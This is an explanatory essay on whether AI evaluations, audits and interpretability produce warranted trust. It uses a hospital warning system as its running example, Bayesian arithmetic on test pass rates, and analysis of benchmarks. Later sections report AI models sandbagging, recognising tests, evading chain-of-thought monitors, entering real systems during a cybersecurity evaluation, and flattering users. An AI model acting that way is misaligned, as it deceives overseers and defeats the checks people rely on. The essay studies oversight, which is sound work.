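# Do evaluations and interpretability earn public trust in AI?

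## What trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust mean

AI assurance is the practice of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems, and explaining how they reach their outputs, to give other people grounds for trusting them. Many policymakers and companies support it because they expect it to increase trust, and expect trust to increase the use of AI. Critics reply that the same tests and explanations can reassure people who ought to stay worried. People often confuse the question of whether an assurance measure raises trust at all with the question of whether it raises trust only where the system deserves it. Distinguishing the two requires several terms that researchers have not used consistently.

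Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that warns nurses when a patient on the ward is about to get worse. The managers have to decide whether to buy it even though the vendor won't share the model and nobody at the hospital could understand how it works anyway. If the system misses a patient, that patient may die.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Other researchers define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. For most purposes, both definitions mean that trust is the willingness to rely on a system or an organisation when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is the actual ability of that system or organisation to do what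 people rely on it to do.

Reliance is what people do with a system's output, whether or not they trust it. A nurse may think an alarm system is unreliable but still answer every alarm because hospital policy requires it. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) found mismatches in both directions in the research they reviewed. Some people say they trust an AI system but never use it. In one preprint on moral advice, people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones, yet changed their minds about equally on the advice of either. A survey of trust and a log of use can therefore give different results and both be accurate.

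Overtrust means relying on a system more than its trustworthiness justifies, and undertrust means relying on it less. Lee and See give examples of both from before the current wave of AI. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the resulting behaviour misuse (overreliance) and disuse (neglect or underuse).

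They also noticed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget that the events they want to detect are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 patients on the ward will get worse. The system catches 18 of them, but it also sounds for one in ten of the other 980. That makes 98 false alarms and 18 true ones, so about five alarms in six are false. A nurse who stops responding is undertrusting the system, if a quick look at a patient is a small burden compared with the harm of missing an emergency. The same nurse could also overtrust it during that shift by skipping rounds because the alarm has been quiet, since it misses two of the 20 patients who get worse.

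Lee and See call too little trust in a system "distrust", which is an awkward term because distrusting a bad system is right. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, call the error "undertrust" and argue that some distrust is healthy. They argue that to correct overtrust, a person has to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a system in a particular case, and that lowering the person's general willingness to rely on it does not do this.

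### Warranted trust

Trust can match trustworthiness by luck. To exclude such cases, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust by its cause. In this account, people always trust a model to keep some "contract", a stated thing it is supposed to do, such as flagging patients who will deteriorate. Their trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change their trust.

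They describe an experiment based on this idea. Researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how good it really is, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and then measure trust again. The amount by which trust changes is the amount that was warranted. They add that few researchers had tried to measure this.

Suppose the ward system is good, and a doctor trusts it because its warnings are phrased in a friendly way. The doctor will benefit from relying on it. But if the vendor replaced the model with a much worse one and kept the phrasing, the doctor would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues make the same point about an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models may often go together, because a rich developer can pay for both, but the interface does not make the model good. They note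 that sociologists tend to call trust between people justified if nobody betrayed it. By that standard, the doctor's trust is justified as long as the system continues to work well.

The case is harder when the system is bad and the auditors make an honest mistake. Independent auditors test the system on several thousand past admissions from hospitals with younger patients, find that it does well and report this in good faith. On this hospital's wards, the system misses a third of the patients who deteriorate. The hospital's trust is unwarranted because the system had no trustworthiness to cause it. Still, this is quite different from trust based on a friendly tone, because if the system had failed on younger patients too, the auditors would have caught it and the hospital would have turned it down. The hospital's trust does depend on how good the system is, but not on the failing that matters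 here.

Jacovi and colleagues word their definition a little loosely here. They say that trustworthiness must cause the trust, but also that this condition holds if some change in the model's capability would change the trust. After a mistaken audit, trust can be sensitive to some changes even though the model is not trustworthy. Their account of testing resolves this ambiguity. They write that trust based on a model's observed behaviour is in essence trust in the evaluation scheme. It is warranted only if the model is trustworthy and the test is too, meaning that only a model able to keep the contract could pass. For that, the recorded outcomes have to be correct, the score has to measure what the contract covers, and the test cases have to resemble the cases the model will meet, whereas the auditors' sample did not resemble the hospital's patients.

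Calling trust unwarranted therefore doesn't imply blame, since the managers behaved sensibly. A better audit could fix their mistake, but no improvement to the friendly phrasing would make the doctor's trust warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues limit this account to trust in the model. They class trust in the developer as trust between people, which intentions and bad luck complicate, and they call the question of whether that trust is warranted "ill-defined". That seems too cautious, because we can still ask whether the hospital would trust the vendor less if the vendor's testing became sloppier. Many people affected by an AI system could hope to answer only this kind of question about warrant.

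### Who is doing the trusting

The nurse who gets the alarms is a user. Users see a system's output day after day, often learn soon afterwards whether it was right, and can overrule it. They are well placed to adjust their trust through experience, though they too will miss rare failures.

The patient did not choose the system and may not know that it exists. A regulator who decides whether the vendor may sell it can demand documents and order tests, but is not the one being treated. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an expert who vouches for a model may not trust it in the strict sense, because the expert may not be exposed to what it does. Regulators do have to trust other people, such as the company that supplied the test results.

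To trust an AI system the way a user does, according to Knowles and Richards (2021) in *The Sanction of Authority*, an ordinary person would need the expertise to judge every system they encountered and the time to keep watching it. They would also need to understand the risks and be able to say no. Because people can mostly do none of this, Knowles and Richards argue, public distrust does not work as a market signal that pushes companies to do better.

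In their view, the object of public trust is AI "as an institution", by which they mean the rules that companies have to follow and the resources for enforcing them, not the companies themselves. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they divide an institution into symbols that people can read (a white coat means a doctor), norms maintained by visible penalties, and the power to make others comply. When they wrote, AI had plenty of published ethical principles but very little of the rest. They propose that developers write documentation for outside auditors, who have the skill to understand it and the authority to act on it. Over time, the auditors' decisions would build up into something like case law. The public would not have to read any of this, and would only need to know that competent people do and that they can enforce the rules.

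They conclude that explaining a model's inner workings to the public has no direct role in public trust, which many researchers on explainable AI would dislike. Doing so may even erode trust by giving people the impression that they are supposed to check these systems themselves. They do want people to be able to challenge AI, in court if necessary.

Knowles and Richards describe the patient's situation convincingly, but they ran no survey or experiment. Their thesis that people distrust AI because they sense the lack of safeguards is a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also conclude that seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy, which is true only if the public can tell real enforcement from the appearance of it. They recommend building trust partly by displaying certificates and telling stories about AI doing good, but a regulator with no inspectors could do both.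 They partly recognize this problem, since they want a genuine audit behind any certificate and want officials to announce when a harmful system has been found and withdrawn. These announcements are probably the best signal on their list, but a layperson who hears of none for a year cannot tell whether the systems improved or the inspectors stopped looking.

### Well-placed trust

In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls raising trust "a stupid aim". People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. O'Neill argues that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim", which means judging whether a particular person or body is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Likewise,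 a hospital can trust a warning system on adult wards but refuse to use it for newborns.

In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill applies this to auditing. She gives audit and other forms of accountability two jobs: to give people a reason to behave well, by finding and penalising bad conduct, and to give non-experts evidence about whom to trust. A scheme can do one job and fail at the other. For example, an audit might force the vendor to fix real faults but produce a report that no patient could use. O'Neill thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

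O'Neill also says in the lecture that polls show trust falling during the decades when accountability grew, and wonders whether accountability was the wrong remedy. But in the 2013 talk, O'Neill finds little evidence in the polls that trust has declined. This makes the historical claim doubtful, but the argument about aims does not depend on it.

O'Neill differs from Knowles and Richards over how much ordinary people need to see. O'Neill wants them to have simple evidence they can use themselves, such as a shop's offer to take back socks with no questions asked. The offer makes the shop vulnerable to the customer, which is good evidence that the shop means what it says. A vendor that agreed in advance to pay for every patient its system missed would give the hospital this kind of evidence, and neither side would have to inspect the model's internals.

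### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI and ethics, thinks it is a mistake to talk about AI in terms of trust. In *No One Should Trust AI*, Bryson (2018) argues that nobody can trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers and AI is a set of techniques for building software. She also argues that nobody should need to trust it, because developers can build AI for accountability. They can log what they did and why, test before release, monitor afterwards, and be held liable unless they can prove that they took proper care. Bryson points to driverless cars, where the public knew within a week of each fatal crash what the car's sensors had picked up and why it acted as it did.

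Many philosophers share the conceptual half of this objection. They hold that real trust depends on things like good will, which a machine does not have, and that we merely rely on AI as we rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not they should. Participants in one preprint found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This shows how people think, but they could be wrong. A better reply is that Lee and See's definition never mentions good will. It fits the managers, who are uncertain, have vulnerable patients, and hold an attitude towards the system that affects what they do. Reserving the word "trust" for something richer would not change the managers' problem. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, add that people who use a technology both rely on it and trust its supplier, so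 the human relationship that Bryson cares about is still present.

The claim that accountability makes trust unnecessary is weaker. Bryson says in a short summary of the article that we would have certain knowledge of who is at fault. But the hospital has to choose before anything has gone wrong, and it can know whom to sue without knowing what the system will do. Bryson also says we can know how likely a system is to perform its task, but the hospital would get that figure from tests somebody else ran on other patients, so it would have to trust the tester. O'Neill, in a text on the University of Cambridge's website, agrees with Bryson that nobody needs trust where they have proof, but points out that all guarantees are incomplete. Someone also has to oversee the people who provide them.

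Bryson is right, however, that talk of trusting "the AI" can shift blame from a company to its product. Everett and colleagues call this agency laundering. When the ward system fails, the vendor and the hospital should answer for it.

### The kinds of assurance

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, before or after its release. The hospital could run the warning system on last year's admissions and compare its alarms with what happened to the patients. Recent general-purpose models are harder to evaluate because they may detect that they are being tested and behave differently from how they behave in use, which is called evaluation awareness.

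In an audit, a company's own staff or outsiders examine the company or one of its systems against stated criteria. They may run evaluations, but they may also read the company's records, interview its engineers and check what it did about complaints.

A certificate, seal or label is a short public sign that a system has passed an audit or reached a grade. It is easy to read because it leaves out almost all the detail. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A pass-or-fail seal makes poor resolution likely, since a system that barely passed gets the same seal as one that did very well.

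Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour, and an explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. That account can be false. The ward system might display "falling oxygen level" as its reason when it was responding to the time at which someone ordered a blood test. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study the computations inside the network. They look for patterns of internal activity that stand for something, change those patterns, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust based on a model's reasoning is warranted only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning matches the user's own idea of good reasoning for the task. Even an accurate explanation can't give this kind of trust to a patient who has no idea how a doctor predicts deterioration.

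Critics use two more terms for misleading assurance. Safety theatre is a visible safety measure that reassures people without reducing risk much. A monthly review committee at the hospital would be safety theatre if it had no power to switch the system off, even if every member was sincere. Safetywashing is presenting other work, such as a gain in capability, as a safety advance. A vendor that made its model faster and announced a breakthrough in patient safety would be safetywashing, even if the faster model was useful. Everett and colleagues describe a similar practice, "machine washing", in which developers use badges for trustworthy AI to win unearned trust, much as companies greenwash their products.

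## The argument that testing and interpretability speed the adoption of AI

One argument for AI assurance is that good systems go unused without it. On this view, hospitals, banks and armies avoid AI because they can't tell whether it is safe. Tests and explanations would let them find out, so they would adopt it sooner.

In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) warned that if AI systems routinely fail or behave unpredictably in ways that can do serious harm, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them", Congress will not pay for them and the public will not support them. The commission took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international software standard. Under that standard, assurance means the grounds for such confidence, and people need stronger grounds the more they depend on a system.

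The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, quotes this warning to support its claim that interpretability could "enable wider AI adoption". But its paraphrase of the warning is about systems that people perceive as unreliable, which is a different claim. If leaders avoid systems because they fail, somebody has to fix the systems. Good evidence would be enough to change leaders' minds if they wrongly believe that good systems will fail, but good publicity might be too. Assurance helps mainly with the mistaken belief, because a test doesn't fix a system by itself.

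Most of the Federation's examples are ways to fix models. It hopes interpretability will help developers update a model's outdated facts, delete secrets it has memorised and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. These fixes would make a model more worth buying even if no buyer had heard of the research. The Federation also wants US agencies to prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI, though it admits that ranking systems by interpretability is hard at present.

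Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He writes that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical organisations don't use AI because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. For some uses, such as mortgage decisions, he says opacity is also a legal obstacle. A bank that turns down a model for this reason may well be right, so it isn't undertrusting the model. Interpretability could show whether the errors are tolerable. Amodei openly says that Anthropic has a commercial interest, because it hopes to win customers in industries that value explanations.

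In *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, Partnership on AI extends the argument to assurance in general. The non-profit, whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, says assurance can help close a "trust gap" and let organisations deploy AI with confidence. It aims for "justified trust", which it defines as well-founded and demonstrable.

The UK government has built this argument into its plans for growth. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it expects that assurance will raise confidence in AI and that this confidence will support adoption. It also wants the assurance industry to grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than £18 billion by 2035. It followed up in June 2026 by launching a consortium with the computing institute BCS, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

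The plainest official version of this argument is in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), which says that Canadians must use AI to benefit from it, and adds: "To use it, they need to trust it." The Canadian government plans a certification scheme to help people identify trustworthy products, and will spend $50 million to expand its AI safety institute, partly so that the institute can evaluate models.

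### The five steps

The argument needs five things to be true.

1. The methods reveal whether a system is safe. Unsafe systems that often pass, or safe ones that often fail, would refute this.
2. The finding reaches the people who decide whether to use the system. This is false if the report stays with the developer, or if the people deciding see a pass mark without the conditions attached to it.
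3. Those people trust the system more when, and only when, it deserves it. An experiment would refute this if a certificate or explanation raised trust in bad systems as much as in good ones, or in neither.
4. Lack of trust is what holds adoption back. If trust rose and use did not, or if most non-users trusted AI but had no use for it, this would be wrong.
5. The added adoption does good. It does not if the new uses harm people more than they help.

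Even if each step in the argument is partly true, the effect on adoption can be small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals lack a good warning system and would benefit from one. Auditors pass the system, half of the hospitals hear about it, and a fifth of those trust it more as a result. For a quarter of these 100 hospitals, distrust was the only obstacle, so the audit leads 25 to adopt the system. If the auditors had wrongly passed a bad system, the same 25 would have adopted that one. A testing error is therefore worse than weak publicity, because it causes harm instead of only reducing the benefit.

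Supporters admit to problems with both the testing and the reporting. The UK government says that the quality of assurance services is unclear and that assurers struggle to get information from the firms they examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also think broad adoption requires trust built on independent scrutiny. They set out four levels of audit for leading AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. AI systems change so often that even an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

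Testers also need access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models before release but has no legal power to demand them. They write that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

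A finding can also reach a buyer with too little detail to be useful. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, notes that a prospective user needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in the user's own setting. The hospital whose auditors had tested the system on younger patients needed this information. Large institutions can ask for it, but a Canadian shopper looking at a certificate can't interview the auditor. According to techUK, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, investors already require assurance evidence, insurers take it into account, and buyers are beginning to make AI governance a contractual obligation.

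### Whether distrust is the obstacle

Governments that want more adoption disagree about what is stopping it. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the US government says the bottleneck is slow adoption, especially by large, established organisations. It lists distrust or lack of understanding as one cause, along with complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. It wants evaluations for regulated industries, and it wants interpretability research because the armed forces can't easily use unpredictable systems where lives are at stake. But its general remedy is a "try-first" culture, including regulatory sandboxes where companies can deploy AI tools quickly and share the results.

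The Canadian government calls low trust and low literacy "the binding constraints" on deeper use of AI, but it also reports that 78 percent of firms that have not adopted AI don't see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. It describes this as a "translation problem" and says the firms are not resisting. Certifying a product would not help a firm that can't think of a use for it. Some of these firms may see no benefit because they expect AI to be unreliable, which the survey answer would not reveal. Still, it's odd to call trust a binding constraint when most non-adopters give a different reason.

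Partnership on AI's argument has a related difficulty because it begins with the claim that adoption is outpacing trust. If so, many organisations are adopting AI without trusting it much, and more trust might not speed them up. Partnership on AI could reply that such adoption is fragile and would collapse after a bad accident. That's plausible, but it concerns how long adoption lasts rather than how fast it happens.

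The claim that distrust is the obstacle to adoption is most convincing for high-stakes uses like those Amodei describes. An air force or a bank often knows what it would do with a reliable system, and a single failure could do it great harm. The claim is less convincing for a small shop that has no idea what to do with AI.

### If alignment turns out to be easy

Some people think alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is turning out to be easy. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) says that current models are "really nice and somewhat naive", even though developers keep training them harder.

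The adoption argument matters a great deal to people who expect nearly all models to be safe anyway. Researchers usually test models and study their internals to find dangerous ones, then fix them or stop their release. If few models are dangerous, this research adds little safety. Its remaining value is to show that the models are safe, so that people don't reject useful systems out of unfounded fear. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own work in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In what it calls optimistic scenarios, it expects its methods for judging safety to "demonstrate that such systems are safe" and its alignment research to speed up beneficial uses.

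The problem with this argument is that a safe system builds up a good record just through use. If an AI system on a hospital ward works, the nurses will notice, other hospitals will hear about it, and nobody will have to look inside the model. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in Transformer, quotes Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment has proved less difficult than people feared because developers can get it wrong repeatedly, survive and learn from their mistakes. The more accurate this view is, the more easily a system can acquire a good record, and the less developers need interpretability to earn trust.

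A track record takes time to build, though. If a system has handled *n* cases without a serious failure, the data rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. A hospital that wants to know that serious failures occur in fewer than one case in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 cases without one. A large hospital group might collect those in months. For a limit of one in a million, it would need about three million cases, and a system meant for rare emergencies may never handle enough. The calculation also holds only if the system and the patients stay the same, and a new version of the model could easily change that. Good tests could shorten the wait, or persuade a cautious institution to run the first trial.

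Anthropic's stronger reply is a warning that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. A model that was only pretending to cooperate with its developers could have a spotless record, and Anthropic hopes that interpretability could expose it where behavioural tests could not. But Anthropic can't make this reply while assuming that alignment is easy. Anyone who takes the possibility of such a model seriously has a safety reason for the research and doesn't need the argument about adoption. If people dismiss that possibility, they can claim only that the research saves time otherwise spent waiting for a track record. That may matter a lot in high-stakes uses, but it is probably a modest benefit elsewhere.

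### Whether faster adoption does good

Leaving a good system unused also harms people. The Canadian government describes a cardiologist in Halifax whose AI application for diagnosing heart murmurs in newborns could cut waiting times by many months. If the tool works and hospitals delay using it for two years out of vague unease, families wait longer than they need to.

The case for speed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital can adopt the warning system now or spend six months on a test that will settle whether it is good. A good system would save ten lives a year. A bad one would cause 30 deaths before anyone noticed and switched it off. Waiting would therefore lose five lives if the system is good and save 30 if it is bad, so the hospital should adopt it now only if it thinks the odds that the system is good are better than six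 to one. If a bad system could cause 3,000 deaths, the odds would have to be better than 600 to one.

Adopting AI quickly is a benefit when people would soon notice a failure and could reverse it, as in most office work, but caution is better when a failure could stay hidden for years or do permanent damage. An extra test is also worth more when its result could change the decision. For example, a hospital that will buy an AI system whatever the auditors find gains nothing by waiting for the audit.

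This calculation ignores who bears the loss. A lender may profit from a model that wrongly refuses some good applicants, and its trust in the model may be reasonable by its own standards, but the applicants still lose. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a broader version of this point in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan (2026) recalled that the benefits of the Industrial Revolution were not shared fairly. Laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Mill owners' distrust of the machines was not the cause of the children's suffering.

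Anthropic also expects structural risks, such as shifts in international power, to remain even in its optimistic scenarios, and to be among the largest risks there. A correct finding that a model does what its users want doesn't show that its wider use is good for everyone else.

The dispute is sharpest over the most powerful models. Sales of today's systems help developers pay for more powerful ones, so faster adoption of a safe model could bring forward a dangerous one. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were accelerating a race through their releases and deals. The reader wrote that even a one-in-three chance of a really pessimistic scenario is a lot to be accelerating towards. Interpretability might speed up development more directly. A critic of the optimists predicts in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that researchers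 who understand models will learn how to make them more capable before they learn how to align them. If either fear is justified, assurance could leave the world worse off even if it is accurate, reaches everyone and earns only deserved trust.

Amodei thinks people can steer AI progress but not stop it, and he wants interpretability to mature before the most powerful systems arrive. He would use export controls on chips to keep democracies ahead of China, then use part of that lead time to work on interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists fears that without faster progress in interpretability, the United States will have to either deploy powerful but opaque systems or slow down and fall behind its rivals. The risk of falling behind gives American officials a reason to speed up the research. It is a weaker reason to think that faster adoption benefits the world, because one country's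 lead comes at another's expense, and a race gives each side a motive to skip tests.

Anthropic has a better answer, which is that the same research would demonstrate safety in an optimistic scenario and supply the evidence for halting development in a pessimistic one. Assurance that works therefore speeds the adoption of good systems and slows the adoption of bad ones. This makes total adoption the wrong measure of success, since an audit that keeps hospitals from buying a bad system is a success. Canada's target is for 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent today. An official who has to meet that target has a reason to welcome any certificate that reassures people, including one given to good and bad systems alike.

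British ministers have lately put less weight on adoption as a reason for testing. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on the day of the speech, Narayan defended independent testing as part of the government's duty to protect the public, which it could not leave to the companies. Narayan also promised in the speech to legislate "wherever necessary". Two months later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, as Business Quarter reported in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds feared that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to technology developed abroad. He was talking about a legal duty to test, so his argument doesn't refute the claim that good test results encourage buyers. But if he is right, compulsory testing may slow a country's adoption of AI,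 and the case for such a law would then have to rest on the harm it prevents.

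## What a passed test or an internal explanation shows about a model

The case for assurance requires tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones. How well a test does this depends on how often each kind passes. A hospital that knows both pass rates can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs given new evidence, to work out how much a pass should change its estimate of the probability that a system is safe.

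Imagine 1,000 ward warning systems, of which 900 are safe. Safe systems pass a certain test 95 percent of the time, so 855 of them pass. If unsafe systems pass 60 percent of the time, 60 of the 100 unsafe ones pass too. A hospital that picks one of the 915 passing systems at random then has a 93.4 percent chance of getting a safe one. Call this the lenient test. On a strict test, which only 20 percent of unsafe systems pass, the chance is 855 in 875, or 97.7 percent. If unsafe systems pass 95 percent of the time, exactly as often as safe ones, the chance is 90 percent, which is what it was before anybody ran the test. In general, if *u* is the share of unsafe systems that pass,

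P(safe, given a pass) = (0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × *u*)

Whether 93.4 percent is enough depends on the stakes. If a failure does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, adopting a system is worthwhile only when it is more than 20 times as likely to be safe as unsafe, which means a confidence above 20/21, or 95.2 percent. An untested system falls short of that, as does one that has passed the lenient test, so only the strict test justifies adoption. If hospitals adopted every system that passed the lenient test, they would gain 855 units of benefit and lose 1,200. The strict test would reduce the loss to 400 and keep the same benefit. Hospitals would break even with a test that about 43 percent of unsafe systems pass.

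A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these tests as one that 95 percent of safe systems pass, so a buyer learns almost nothing from that figure alone. The hospital's confidence after a pass also depends on what share of systems are safe to begin with. If only half were safe, a pass on the strict test would raise its confidence to just 82.6 percent. Two people with different views of how hard alignment is can therefore reason correctly from the same result and still disagree about whether to use the model.

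Nobody knows *u* for advanced AI models. To measure it directly, researchers would need many models already known to be unsafe in the ways that matter. They haven't measured it, but they have found several ways an unsafe model can pass.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. A model that breaks into a practice server can break into that kind of server. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have tested it badly.

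Their best example is a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. With it, the model exploited 71 percent of the overflows on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who saw only the first result could have concluded in good faith that the model was nearly harmless at this task.

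Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent. Such a failure can't make us certain, but we can still learn a lot from a search. If skilled testers would bring out a dangerous ability in 80 percent of the models that have it, only 20 percent of the dangerous models would pass, and the search would be as good as the strict test. But nobody can check the 80 percent figure, and the jump from 5 to 71 shows how far off such an estimate could be.

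How thorough the search must be depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, testers only need to be better than the people who might misuse the model. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. They lose those advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or somebody steals them. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not outdo a government with a large budget and its own specialists.

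A model that acts on its own against its developers' wishes is harder to test, because it may be better at using its abilities than the testers are at bringing them out. It might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an exercise where one team built sandbagging models and another tried to spot them, neither behavioural tests nor simple methods of reading the models' internals could consistently tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability. Further training can bring out some models' hidden abilities, but it needs examples of the task done well, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and nobody can supply those for an attack that no human has thought of.

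Developers also test today's model to decide whether it is safe to build the next one. They look for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursor appears early enough for someone to test for it before the dangerous ability arrives. A single improvement in training could produce both at once.

Tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, have a similar asymmetry. Testers can build a honeypot, a situation in which the model could do harm and apparently get away with it. They learn something definite if the model does harm, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or the honeypot may have been the wrong one. Tests can also miss ordinary faults. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI had tested the update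 before release, but the problem became apparent only when users complained. Goodfire is an interpretability company and has an interest in showing that behavioural tests fall short, but the example is fair. The fault was visible in ordinary conversations, and the update passed testing without the model having to conceal anything.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested, because test scenarios tend to contain odd details and suspiciously convenient temptations. This evaluation awareness isn't a problem with a ward warning system, which can't detect that its data come from last year's admissions.

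Developers report on this in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

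These findings weaken the evidence from a pass, but they don't show that either model is unsafe. A safe model can also recognise a test and behave as it would anywhere else. Suppose the strict test works as intended on unsafe models that don't notice it, but 95 percent of those that do notice it pass. If half of the unsafe models notice, 57.5 percent of unsafe models pass, and the hospital's confidence that a model is safe after a pass falls from 97.7 to 93.7 percent. Once about 30 percent of unsafe models can notice the test, a pass no longer justifies adoption.

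Developers often learn that a model suspects a test because it writes this in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. But models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counts of written suspicions are therefore also a lower bound on how often models suspect a test, and a fall in the count could mean either that models are suspicious less often or that they write down fewer of their suspicions. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence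 & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Its later assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, so to that extent its tests had worked. But this also means that developers release models with known faults they judge acceptable, and they have commercial reasons to judge generously.

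### Scores that measure something else

Much of the public evidence about safety comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A model can score well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with what the benchmark is named for. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks simply rank models by general capability.

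They first gave each model a capability score based on its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. To calculate it, they used a statistical method called principal component analysis, which found the weighted combination of results that varied most across the models. They did this separately for 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that makes a chatbot. The score captured about 71 percent of the variation among chat models and 78 percent among base models. They then adjusted every safety score so that higher meant safer, and compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

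| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used to study how people could oversee superhuman AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
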